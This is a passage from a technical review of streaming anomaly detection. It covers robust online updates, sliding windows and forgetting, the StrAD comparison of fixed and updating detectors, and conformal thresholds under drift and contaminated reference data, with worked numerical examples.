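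where a and b are positive constants. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by exp(−f/a) / (exp(−f/a) + b), a weight that approaches zero when f is large. The table compares the pull on an estimated mean for a = 2, b = 0.1 and f equal to half the squared distance.

| Distance of reading | Ordinary gradient | Clipped at 5 | LEARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.54 |
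| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | practically 0 |

The method does not need to know the number of outliers. According to the 2026 abstract, its regret on uncorrupted readings matches the known lower bound when the parameter's range is bounded, and is within logarithmic factors of the best possible when it is not. An earlier preprint, *LEARN* (Barik, Krishna and Tan, 2024), gives the regret in the bounded case as √(VT) + K, ignoring constants, where V is the total distance the best estimate moves from round to round.

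This result is stronger than the one for clipping, but it is less useful for a noisy sensor than it appears. When the task is to estimate a mean, the best estimate for a single round is the reading itself, so ordinary noise adds to V as if it were drift. With unit noise and no drift, V is about 1.13T and √(VT) is about 1.06T. The bound then grows in proportion to the length of the stream and guarantees nothing. In the bounded case, the engineer also needs V to set the step size.

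The method also handles sudden jumps poorly. After a jump of 10, the new readings have almost no effect, so the estimate stays where it was, much like the buffer's. The guarantee technically still holds because the preprint's bound includes a factor of 1 + b · exp(B/a), where B is the largest loss on an uncorrupted reading. In this example B is 50 and the factor is about seven billion. The method is better suited to gradual drift, where normal readings stay close to the estimate.

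In the preprint's regression experiment with 100,000 rounds and no outliers, LEARN had clearly higher regret than ordinary gradient descent because its cautious early updates were small. As the number of outliers increased to about 2,150, LEARN's regret stayed roughly the same, while the other methods deteriorated. With outliers in a quarter of the rounds, regret kept rising for every method.

### Low regret and missed anomalies

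All these guarantees concern the error of an estimate, but an operator cares about alarms. This mismatch is greatest for FITNESS, because its regret leaves out the corrupted readings, which the detector is supposed to catch. In both versions of the noise-free example, a detector that uses the newest reading as its estimate of normal has zero regret by this measure, but it also gives every reading an anomaly score of zero and so never raises an alarm.

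The simple version of FITNESS comes close to this for extreme outliers. Its anomaly score is the distance between the reading and the estimate, and the window rule keeps that distance within the tolerance. With c = 3 and a long history of readings at 0, a reading of 5 gets a score of 4.6 and a reading of 10 gets 5. A reading of 20 is the only one in its window, so it gets a score of 0. The autoencoder version starts each update from the previous model, so a single reading cannot completely replace the estimate. The AUPRC figures are therefore better evidence about detection than the regret bounds.

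Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy remove this loophole by counting every reading, but the average error is still a poor guide to the detection rate. An average error of 0.1 could mean that the estimate is always 0.1 too high, which lowers the detection rate in the running example from 95% to 94%. It could also mean that the estimate is exact 99% of the time and 10 units too high the other 1%, during which the monitor would miss practically every anomaly from N(4,1). Outliers cause many of the large errors, so large errors are likely to occur during a fault.

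### A bearing that wears out

The FITNESS paper gives wear in industrial machines as an example of gradual drift that a detector should adapt to. But adapting to wear would be a mistake for a monitor meant to catch worn bearings.

Suppose a healthy bearing's vibration follows N(0,1), and wear raises the mean by 0.001 per reading until the bearing is close to failure at a mean of 4. At one reading a minute, this takes just under three days. A fixed detector with a threshold of 2.326 raises an alarm on 95% of readings by the end. An updating detector subtracts the average of the last 126 readings, which lags the current mean by only about 0.06. Its alarm rate therefore rises from about 1.0% to 1.2%, too small a change for an operator to notice. The updating detector's regret is close to the lowest that any averaging window could achieve because it tracks the drifting mean closely, but this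 tracking also makes it miss the failure.

Now suppose the vibration rises by the same amount because the pump is working harder during a heatwave. The updating detector correctly raises no alarm, while the fixed detector raises false alarms on 95% of readings. The vibration readings can be identical in both cases, so no window rule, clipping level or robust loss can tell them apart. The engineer has to find the cause from other evidence, such as the pump's load, a neighbouring pump in the same heat, or an inspection of the bearing.

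## Detectors that keep updating and detectors left fixed

An updating detector eventually accepts a lasting change as normal, whether the cause is wear or warm weather. The update rule determines how soon.

### How detectors update

A detector with a sliding window keeps the last w readings, drops the oldest when a new one arrives, and re-estimates what is normal from the readings it still holds. With a tumbling window, the detector judges new readings against one full block while it fills the next, then replaces the old block with the new one. This takes less computation, but the newest reading in the reference block can be a whole block old.

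Exponential forgetting needs no stored readings. With a forgetting rate of λ, the estimate m of the normal level moves a share λ of the way towards each new reading x:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + λ(xₜ − mₜ₋₁).

This is the previous section's gradient step without the clipping. At λ = 0.01, a reading loses half its weight about every 69 steps. A plain average of the last 2/λ − 1 = 199 readings has the same noise and the same lag behind a steady drift. But a burst of outliers drops out of the plain average completely after 199 readings, while its effect on the exponentially weighted estimate only fades.

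Parrino and colleagues distinguish detectors that update only their counts from those that change their structure. HSTree builds its trees once and then counts how many recent points pass through each branch. A robust random cut forest splits the data at random, much as an isolation forest does, but changes its trees by inserting each new point and deleting the oldest. A point gets a high anomaly score if removing it would greatly simplify the trees. Changing the trees takes more computation than counting, but it lets the forest add detail where the original data had none.

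MemStream updates only from readings that look normal. It compresses each reading with an autoencoder and computes an anomaly score by comparing the result with a small memory of normal examples. If the score is low enough, the reading replaces the oldest example. The memory can therefore follow gradual drift better than the growing buffer described earlier, but MemStream fails in the same way after a large jump.

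Other detectors retrain when a change detector signals drift. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, VAE++ESDD, that combines this with routine updates. It runs ten variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a probability distribution instead of a single point. Each model periodically retrains on 1,000 to 3,000 recent readings. Ten change detectors monitor the reconstruction errors, and the system starts saving readings when any of them first issues a warning. If all ten then signal drift, the system discards its models and trains new ones on the saved readings.

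In the examples that Li and colleagues plot, about ten readings separate the warning from the alarm, so the new models start from a tiny sample in which a single outlier would be 10% contamination. False drift alarms also do harm, because the system then discards models trained on far more data. When the researchers used one change detector instead of ten, it raised a false alarm in each of two tests, and accuracy dropped noticeably both times.

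The amount of recent data used for routine updates also matters. In one test, a single model adapted to a sudden drift sooner with a training window of 100 readings than with one of 2,000, but it was more accurate in the end with the longer window.

### Slow faults that stay below the threshold

With exponential forgetting, it is possible to calculate which faults the detector will absorb. Suppose a fault raises the readings by r standard deviations per step, and the anomaly score s is the distance from a new reading to the current estimate. Leaving out noise, each step adds r to the score because the fault has grown and subtracts λs because the estimate has moved:

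sₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)sₜ + r.

The score stops rising when these two changes cancel out, at s = r/λ. With λ = 0.01 and a threshold of 2.326, the average score never reaches the threshold if the fault grows by less than about 0.023 per reading, however large the fault becomes. At 0.02 per reading, the machine is 20 standard deviations from its healthy state after 1,000 readings, but its average score is only 2.

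Noise pushes some readings over the threshold, so an operator may still see a rise in alarms. The table shows the alarm rate once the score has settled. Without a fault, the alarm rate would be 1.0%.

| Growth per reading | Readings until the fault reaches 4 standard deviations | Average score | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.1 | 1.3% |

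An operator would certainly notice the fastest of these faults but would probably miss the slowest. A fixed detector with the same threshold would raise an alarm on 95% of readings once any of these faults reached 4 standard deviations.

With a smaller λ, the detector can catch slower faults, but false alarms last longer after a harmless jump. At λ = 0.001, the limit falls to about 0.0023 per reading, but after a harmless jump of 4 standard deviations, the average score stays above the threshold for about 542 readings, compared with 54 at λ = 0.01.

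The repair causes another problem. If a technician fixes the machine when the fault has reached 20 standard deviations, the estimate of normal is at about 18, far above healthy readings. A detector that flags only high readings raises no alarm, but it also misses all but very large new faults until the estimate falls. With λ = 0.01, a new fault of 4 standard deviations would not bring the average score over the threshold until about 236 readings after the repair, or almost four hours at one reading a minute.

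### A detector that selects its own training data

Many updating detectors learn only from readings they did not flag, to keep outliers out of their training data. This can raise the false-alarm rate even if the stream contains no outliers and no drift.

Suppose normal readings follow N(0,1) and the detector flags anything more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. At first it flags 4.6% of readings. If it then re-estimates the standard deviation from the rest, it gets 0.88 instead of 1, because it has left out the most extreme values. The alarm limit moves in to 1.76, and the detector now flags about 8% of normal readings. The next estimate leaves these out too and comes to 0.82.

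In general, if the detector keeps readings within k estimated standard deviations and its current estimate is σ, the next estimate is given by

σ′² = 1 − 2aφ(a) / (2Φ(a) − 1), with a = kσ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(a) is the probability of a value below a. For k = 2, the estimate settles at about 0.73 and the false-alarm rate at about 15%.

| Cut-off in standard deviations | False-alarm rate at first | False-alarm rate after many updates |
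|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.31% |

At a cut-off of 3 standard deviations, the effect hardly matters. At cut-offs of √3 (about 1.73) or less, the estimate shrinks towards zero and the detector eventually flags almost everything. This happens because a narrow slice from the middle of a normal distribution is almost flat, and the standard deviation of a flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3.

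The engineer can correct for this by dividing each new estimate by the expected shrinkage factor, 0.88 for a cut-off of 2. The minimum covariance determinant needs a similar correction. But the factor of 0.88 holds only for normally distributed readings, and many anomaly scores have long tails. A wider cut-off avoids the problem but lets in more outliers. MemStream's admission limit involves the same choice, because a strict limit also keeps out rarer kinds of normal reading.

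### AnDri

Some streams return to earlier states, and a detector that forgets old data has to relearn them each time. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) addresses this with AnDri, which stores normal patterns and switches them on and off. It compares short stretches of a series with these patterns instead of judging single readings. Each pattern is the average of a cluster of similar stretches that occurred close together in time.

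A stretch counts fully towards a pattern if it lies within the pattern's distance limit, and counts less the further outside it lies. The limit is the average distance between the pattern and the members of its cluster, plus three standard deviations. A pattern stays active as long as enough recent stretches match it. The anomaly score is a stretch's distance to the nearest active pattern. In road traffic, for instance, the weekday pattern can become inactive over a long holiday and active again afterwards without retraining.

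If no pattern is active, AnDri searches for a new cluster among the recent stretches. It accepts a cluster as normal only if the cluster is large enough and differs from all known patterns. Isolated anomalies can't form such a cluster, but a fault that repeats often can. When the researchers lowered the minimum cluster size, AnDri began to treat short bursts of abnormal rainfall at one weather station as normal.

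Park and colleagues compared AnDri with six other detectors on six datasets. Peak F1 is the highest F1 at any threshold. The table gives the highest score among the six other detectors on each measure.

| Data | AUROC, AnDri | AUROC, best of six | Peak F1, AnDri | Peak F1, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Road traffic | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Cloud servers and traffic (NAB) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
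| Air temperature | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Company servers (SMD) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Simulated machinery (CATS) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

AnDri did best on the first four collections, where each series records one quantity. Series in the other two record many quantities at once, so AnDri has to process each quantity separately and then combine the scores. On these, it matched or nearly matched the best AUROC but had a clearly lower peak F1. For the single-quantity series, Park and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate during drift that was 76% lower on average, with a detection rate similar to that of SAND, an older clustering method.

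AnDri would be a poor choice for detecting a slow rise in level, because both distance measures in the paper subtract each stretch's own mean before comparing it with a pattern. If a bearing's average vibration rose without changing the signal's shape, the rise would not affect the score.

### DyMETER

DyMETER, described in *Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), changes the model for each input instead of retraining it. It starts with an ordinary autoencoder trained on historical data. A small second network, the controller, estimates how uncertain it is that an input matches the conditions in the training data. The controller learns from labels that the system generates itself, which mark inputs with large reconstruction errors as unfamiliar and those with small errors as familiar. It ignores inputs about which it is too uncertain.

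When the controller's uncertainty suggests that conditions have changed, a third network calculates an adjustment to the autoencoder's parameters for that input, which the adjusted autoencoder then reconstructs. DyMETER also moves its threshold using recent reconstruction errors and a window of uncertain inputs, and it can update the underlying model offline if uncertainty accumulates.

This avoids constant retraining, but it has a risk similar to that of estimating normal from the newest reading. If the adjustment fits the autoencoder too closely to the input it is judging, an anomaly could reconstruct well and score low.

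Zhu and colleagues report that DyMETER significantly outperforms existing detectors across many applications. Independent results are less encouraging for METER, an earlier detector that also uses a second network to adjust its parameters. In Park and colleagues' tests on six collections, METER never had the highest score on either measure. On seven of their ten datasets, Li and colleagues found it less accurate than a model left fixed. DyMETER may perform differently because its threshold moves, so these results are only a reason for caution about it.

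### The StrAD benchmark

Researchers usually compare a new updating detector only with other updating detectors, which cannot show whether updating was worthwhile. Parrino and colleagues compared 19 fixed methods with 10 updating ones in StrAD, a benchmark they presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026. It uses 200 real series from 17 datasets, including heart recordings, industrial sensors, servers, spacecraft telemetry and card payments. The team used 20 series to choose settings for the updating methods and the other 180 for testing.

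The researchers trained each method that needed training on the first part of a series. They scaled the data using the mean and standard deviation of that part alone, so later anomalies could not affect the scaling.

The fixed methods did much better on average. The researchers repeated the comparison with less training data to check whether this result depended on having plenty of it. The table covers the 142 series that had at least 1,000 training readings.

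| Training data used | Mean AUPRC, fixed | Mean AUPRC, updating | Lead of fixed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.281 | 0.171 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.270 | 0.184 | 47% |

The fixed methods lost only about 4% of their AUPRC when the training data was halved. The updating methods did slightly better with less initial data, which accounted for much of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups. Neither group was accurate in absolute terms.

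The best method overall was a fixed one, a convolutional neural network that predicts each reading from the ones before it. The best updating method, SWKNN, scores a reading by its distance from its neighbours in a sliding window. No other updating method ranked in the top half, and seven of the bottom ten methods were updating ones. In every application area, the best fixed methods matched or beat the best updating ones.

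Updating methods did relatively well on point anomalies, which are isolated odd readings. On series that contained only these, Parrino and colleagues found no significant difference among the four best fixed and four best updating methods. This subset is smaller than the full benchmark, so they could have missed a real difference. Still, the result suggests that most of the gap between fixed and updating methods comes from anomalies that last for a stretch of time. The researchers note that many updating methods come from work on single outliers.

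Fixed methods need more computation. The CNN could still score about 770 readings a second, which is fast enough for a heart monitor or many vibration sensors but far too slow for a fast network link. An operator there may need one of the lighter updating methods, regardless of its accuracy on the benchmark.

### The drifting series

Many of the 200 series hardly drift, so the overall result could mean only that updating is unnecessary when normal data stay the same. Parrino and colleagues therefore selected a subset called TSB-drift. They divided each series into blocks as long as its training part and made a histogram of each measured quantity in each block. They compared every pair of blocks using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical histograms and highest for histograms that do not overlap.

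For each pair of blocks, they kept the largest divergence among all the measured quantities. They ranked the series by the highest of these values, broke ties by the average, and took the top 75, though the paper's breakdown by dataset adds up to 73. All the selected series had a maximum divergence of at least 0.65. A synthetic series in which only the noise level increased reached about 0.3.

Compared with their results on the other series, most updating methods lost less accuracy on the drifting series than most fixed methods did. HSTree, the updating method that lost the most, lost less than seven of the fixed methods did. But methods that score low on the other series have less accuracy to lose, and the two groups of series also differ in how hard their anomalies are to find. Fixed methods still had the large majority of the highest scores on the drifting series.

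The researchers also compared the four best fixed methods with the four best updating methods for each type of drift. The two groups performed almost equally under sudden changes, periodic drift and drift with no clear pattern. Under continuous drift, the fixed methods still led, by about half as much as on the series without drift. This is surprising, because a sliding window ought to handle steady, gradual drift well.

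Their explanation is that the best fixed methods learn the shape of a signal and can recognise it at a different level. The CNN's inputs also follow the drift, even though its parameters stay fixed. If it has learned to predict the next reading relative to the last few, a slow change in level hardly affects its error. For the same reason, it may miss a slow fault, so what a fixed model treats as normal can still change as the data drifts.

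Selecting series by their most changeable quantity also makes the subset easier for fixed methods than its name suggests. Only 15% of the quantities drifted in one industrial dataset and 13% in the server data, and these two datasets supplied more than half of the subset. A detector that monitors 38 quantities may cope well if only five of them drift. The selection also used no labels, so a block that looked different because of a long anomaly could have counted as drift.

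### Whether updating itself is to blame

StrAD shows that the available fixed methods outperform the available updating ones, but the two groups also use different kinds of model, so this doesn't establish that switching off a detector's updates would improve it. The fixed group includes large neural networks that model sequences. Most of the updating methods are lightweight ones based on distances, counts or random projections, which would probably be poor at recognising long anomalies even without updates.

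A fair test would run one model with and without updates on the same series. The closest comparison is between KNN, which stays fixed, and SWKNN, which updates, since both score a reading by its nearest neighbours. KNN was among the four best fixed methods, and three fixed methods came ahead of SWKNN in the overall ranking of the leading methods. If the paper lists those four in order of rank, KNN was the one that did not rank ahead of SWKNN, so updating may have helped this type of model or at least not harmed it.

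Parrino and colleagues also compared giving each fixed method the whole series with training it on the first part alone. Nearest-neighbour methods did better with less data, because similar anomalies can mask one another over a whole series. Isolation forests did worse, and autoencoders hardly changed. More recent reference data may therefore help one kind of model and harm another, a difference that is hidden when results are averaged over all methods.

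Even so, updating itself may cause some of the misses. As tuned in the benchmark, SWKNN keeps a window of 64 readings and compares each reading with its 40 nearest neighbours. If a fault produces similar readings for several minutes, each new reading after about the first 40 has 40 close neighbours from the same fault and scores as normal. A fixed KNN whose training data contain no such fault would keep flagging it.

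The tuning may also have put updating methods at a disadvantage. Each method used the same settings for every test series, although the right window depends on how fast normal data drift and how long anomalies last. A window of 64 readings could cover a few seconds for a heart monitor and many hours for a weather station. An engineer who knows the machine could probably choose a better window.

### Studies that favour updating

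*Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda, 2025) found a much larger advantage for updating than StrAD found for fixed methods. Its streams came from three public datasets of traffic between small connected devices. Each stream had four phases, each mixing harmless traffic with one type of attack. A random forest trained on the first phase and then left fixed averaged an F1 of 0.638 over 30 runs. An adaptive random forest, which replaces trees whose performance declines, reached 0.988.

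This result depends on the adaptive forest receiving the correct label for each sample immediately after classifying it, which few operators could provide. Both forests are also classifiers that learn from examples of attacks, and the fixed one had not been trained on the attacks in later phases. A novelty detector can flag an attack without having been trained on it.

Carnier and colleagues also had to make the drift severe before the fixed forest failed. The forest performed well on a stream from a single dataset despite the new attacks. They attributed this to a lack of variety in the data, so they alternated between datasets and types of attack. The experiment is good evidence that immediate labels make updating worthwhile after abrupt changes, but it provides little evidence about unlabelled gradual drift.

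Li and colleagues' comparison is more relevant because they tested variational autoencoders with and without updates and gave neither version labels from the stream. Their main measure, G-mean, is the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of normal inputs that raise no alarm. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Data | Change in normal data | Fixed | Routine updates | Updates and retraining after drift alarms |
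|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine (synthetic) | Normal and anomalous regions swap | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.791 |
| Handwritten digits | Normal changes from 0 to 2 | 0.490 | 0.715 | 0.799 |
| Forest | Normal gains two more types of forest | 0.308 | 0.677 | 0.817 |
| Vibration (simulated) | Mean rises from 0 to 3 over 1,000 readings | 0.884 | 0.910 | 0.945 |
| Heart recordings | Unknown | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.845 |

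Routine updates improved G-mean on all ten datasets, from 0.61 to 0.72 on average, and adding the drift alarms raised it to 0.82. This is the best evidence here that updating can help when the type of model stays the same. But the largest gains came where the researchers had abruptly changed what counted as normal. In the Sine data, they made the old normal region anomalous, which guarantees that a fixed model will fail.

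The researchers created gradual drift only in the simulated vibration data. There, routine updates raised G-mean by just 0.026 but raised AUROC, calculated over recent readings, from 0.557 to 0.746, so updating improved the ranking of the inputs more than one would infer from G-mean alone. On the heart recordings, the only data to which the researchers added no change, routine updates made almost no difference to either measure.

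Even the full system would raise too many alarms for most operators. Its average false-alarm rate ranged from 6% to 34%. On the digits in the table, it caught 96% of anomalies but flagged 34% of normal images. If anomalies made up 1% of the stream, only about 3% of its alarms would be for actual anomalies. The rate is high partly because the system was designed with a threshold only one standard deviation above the mean error and lets any one of its ten models raise an alarm.

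### Readings chosen to mislead the detector

In security monitoring, an attacker who can influence the stream may supply readings that shift what an updating detector treats as normal, so that it later accepts readings it should flag. A fixed detector avoids this after deployment, but its reference data may have been compromised before then.

A defender can calculate how far such readings could move a simple detector. Suppose it estimates normal by exponential forgetting and learns only from readings within a distance c of its estimate. Legitimate readings are centred on 0, and at most a share q of all readings comes from the outsider. If the estimate is at a distance D from 0, legitimate readings pull it back in proportion to (1 − q)D on average. The outsider's readings can push it away in proportion to at most qc. On average, the estimate therefore settles no further away than

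D = qc / (1 − q).

With c = 4 and q = 5%, the limit is 0.21 standard deviations, and the detection rate for anomalies from N(4,1) would fall from 95% to 93% at worst. With q = 20%, the limit is 1 standard deviation and the detection rate could fall to 75%. The calculation assumes that the detector keeps learning from nearly all legitimate readings. This assumption fails as q approaches 50%, and the limit then no longer holds.

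The forgetting rate does not appear in the formula, so slower forgetting does not reduce how far the estimate can eventually move, though it gives operators more time to notice a shift. The share q has a much larger effect, and operators can often control it. For example, a network operator can cap how much of the reference data comes from any one device or account.

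## Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Every detector described so far needs a threshold, and its false-alarm rate is calculated by assuming that the scores of normal inputs follow a known distribution, which real scores seldom do. Conformal methods choose the threshold by ranking scores, which puts a proven upper limit on the false-alarm rate whatever the distribution. The proof requires new normal inputs to be exchangeable with the reference data, and both drift and contamination break that condition.

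### Conformal p-values

Observations are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent readings from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but readings from a machine that is warming up are not, because later ones tend to be higher.

To use the method, an engineer trains a scoring function on one set of normal data and then scores n other normal inputs. For a new input with score s, the conformal p-value is

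p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most the target rate α. With 999 reference scores and a target of 1%, this happens when at most nine reference scores equal or exceed the new one, so the threshold is the tenth-highest reference score.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain why this limits false alarms. If the new input is normal and exchangeable with the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector raises an alarm only for the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, and ties can only lower it.

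The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scoring function is. Random scores would also give a 1% false-alarm rate, but the detector would catch only 1% of anomalies. But the engineer has to set the threshold on data that wasn't used for training, or new normal inputs would rank too high and raise too many alarms.

With n reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a 1% false-alarm target can never raise an alarm if it has fewer than 99 reference scores.

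The guarantee is also an average over all possible reference sets, so the actual false-alarm rate with any one set can be above the target. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 reference scores and a 1% target, 90% of sets give a rate between about 0.54% and 1.57%. With 9,999 scores, the range narrows to between 0.84% and 1.17%.

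An adjustment can also make p-values valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference scores, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. An operator who wants this stronger guarantee therefore has to accept a lower detection rate or collect more reference data.

### How drift and contamination break the premise

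Under drift, a new normal input comes from a different distribution than the reference scores, so its place in the ranking is no longer random. In the running example, a rise of one standard deviation in normal scores raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%, and the p-values do not prevent this. Under contamination, a new normal input comes from the same distribution as the normal reference scores, but the reference set also contains outliers. These usually rank highest, which pushes normal inputs down the ranking.

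Consecutive readings that resemble one another also break exchangeability. If the reference set covers a long period and nothing drifts, the average false-alarm rate can still be close to the target, but the false alarms come in bursts.

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) applies a general bound on how far drift can raise the false-alarm rate above its target, α. Each reference score is assigned a distance, which is how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if that score and the new one swapped places. The false-alarm rate is at most α plus the average of these distances, which are all zero when the data are exchangeable.

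The limit holds for any drift, but it can be far above the true false-alarm rate. Suppose normal scores rise by 0.001 standard deviations per reading and the noise is independent. With the last 999 readings as reference data, the limit is about 28%, while the true rate is about 2.7%. With only the last 99, the limit is 3.8% and the true rate about 1.1%. Drift affects the shorter window less, but the window's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which readings it happens to contain. Even without drift, that rate would vary between about 0.05% and 3% in nine cases out of ten.

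### Contaminated threshold data

With a large reference set, the conformal threshold is the level that a share α of the reference scores exceed. If F is the true false-alarm rate, D the detection rate for anomalies like those in the reference data, and ε the contamination rate, then

(1 − ε)F + εD = α.

The table gives the solution for the running example, with a 1% target and outliers drawn from N(4,1). The scoring function is sound, so the threshold causes all the damage.

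| Contamination rate | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 2.55 | 0.54% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.96 | 0.15% | 85% |
| 2% | 4.00 | 0.003% | 50% |
| 5% | 4.84 | 0.00007% | 20% |

At 5% contamination, the false-alarm rate is far below 1%, so the guarantee still holds, but the detector misses four anomalies in five. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, the operator gets about 200 alarms per million inputs. Nearly all of them are real, so the detector seems to work very well.

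The equation also shows that the detection rate can never exceed α/ε, however far the anomalies lie from normal data. With a 1% target and 5% contamination, the detector would catch only 20% of anomalies, even if they came from N(100,1). A threshold based on the median and MAD still catches 93% of anomalies from N(4,1), but it assumes that normal scores follow a normal distribution.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a version of this result for reference sets of any size. With n₀ normal inputs and n₁ outliers in the reference data, the false-alarm rate is at most

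α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − G),

where G is the expected share of the outliers that score no higher than the threshold. For 950 normal inputs and 50 outliers, with G at 0.8, the limit is about 0.001%. The false-alarm rate stays below its target as long as G is less than 1 − α, that is, as long as outliers exceed the threshold more often than the target rate.

Outliers with low scores, such as typical values repeated by a stuck sensor, have the opposite effect. If all the outliers score below the threshold, the false-alarm rate becomes α/(1 − ε), which is only 1.05% at 5% contamination. An attacker who could replace the highest-scoring 5% of normal readings with ordinary ones would raise the rate to about 6%.

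*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about high-scoring outliers and describes the method as failing safe. That description is reasonable for physicists, who consider a false discovery worse than a missed one, but not for bearing monitoring, where a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm.

### Removing outliers with a few labels

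An engineer could remove the highest-scoring share of the reference data, but this also removes the normal inputs that determine the threshold. In the running example with 5% contamination, removing the top 5% gives a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. If the engineer guesses 10% contamination and removes that share instead, the rate rises to about 6%.

Bashari and colleagues instead ask a person to label the m highest-scoring reference inputs. Their method, Label-Trim, removes only the confirmed outliers and computes p-values from the rest. They prove that the false-alarm rate exceeds the target by at most about 1/n₀ if m is no more than α(n + 1) and the remaining outliers tend to score high. For 50 labels and a 1% target, the limit on m requires at least 4,999 reference inputs.

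They tested the method on six image collections, with photographs from CIFAR-10 as normal data and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows averages over the six. The detection rates are relative to those of the standard method, which uses the contaminated data unchanged.

| Method | False-alarm rate at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination | Relative detection rate at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination |
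|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Removing the top scores without labels | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| All outliers removed (impossible in practice) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Fifty labels recovered most of the lost detections. A small clean reference set built from the same labels detected nothing, because the smallest p-value from 50 inputs is about 2%, which is above the 1% target for false alarms. Removing every outlier from data with 5% contamination raised detection by 96% at the 1% target, but by only 45% at a 3% target.

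The number of labels has to be comparable to the number of outliers. In a reference set of 10,000 with 500 outliers from N(4,1), 50 labels would raise the detection rate only from 20% to about 30%, and 100 labels, the most the proof covers, would raise it to about 40%. But the researchers found on one dataset that false alarms stayed at the target even with more labels than the proof covers.

Checking whether a reference set is contaminated takes less work than cleaning it. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes tests that compare a whole dataset with a small clean sample. In one simulation, the best of these tests detected contamination almost every time with 20 clean inputs. An engineer could use such a test to decide which batches are worth labelling.

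### Weighting old scores to match new conditions

If drift is a covariate shift, the engineer can sometimes keep the old reference scores by changing how much each one counts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each reference input by the density ratio w(x), which is the probability density of x under new conditions divided by its density under old ones. The weighted p-value is

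p = (w(x) + total weight of reference scores at least as high as s) / (w(x) + total weight of all reference scores).

Suppose a plant ran a pump at high load for 10% of the reference period and now does so half the time. Normal scores follow N(0,1) at low load and N(1,1) at high load. With the old 1% threshold of 2.59, the false-alarm rate rises to about 3.1%. The density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for high-load readings and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for low-load readings. Weighting the reference scores by these ratios raises the threshold to 3.08 and restores the 1% average, but the rate is 1.9% at high load and 0.1% at low load. An engineer with enough readings at each load could instead set a separate threshold for each and get 1% at both.

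Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%. However, the weighted intervals used the exact density ratio, which an operator would not know.

Weighting also makes the reference set effectively smaller. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

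(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For 1,000 pump readings, 100 of them at high load, this gives an effective size of 360. If only ten had been at high load, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective size would be about 40. The smallest possible p-value for a new high-load reading would then be 50/1,050, or 4.8%, so a detector with a 1% target could never raise an alarm at high load. If the reference data contained no high-load readings, weighting could not correct for their absence.

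A guarantee based on the largest weight alone can be too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a density ratio of about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Scaling the guarantee by the largest ratio is equivalent to having a reference set 21 times smaller. But the two ratios imply that the region holds about 0.05% of the old data, so the effective sample size falls by only about a fifth.

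Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measured how weighting affects detection on nine small and medium-sized datasets, limiting false alarms to an average of 10% of all alarms. On a breast-cancer dataset with 178 training examples, the unweighted method caught 28% of anomalies and the weighted one caught none. On a dataset with 1,482 examples, both caught every anomaly. The researchers split the data at random without adding a shift, so these results mainly show how much weighting reduces detection when there is little shift to correct.

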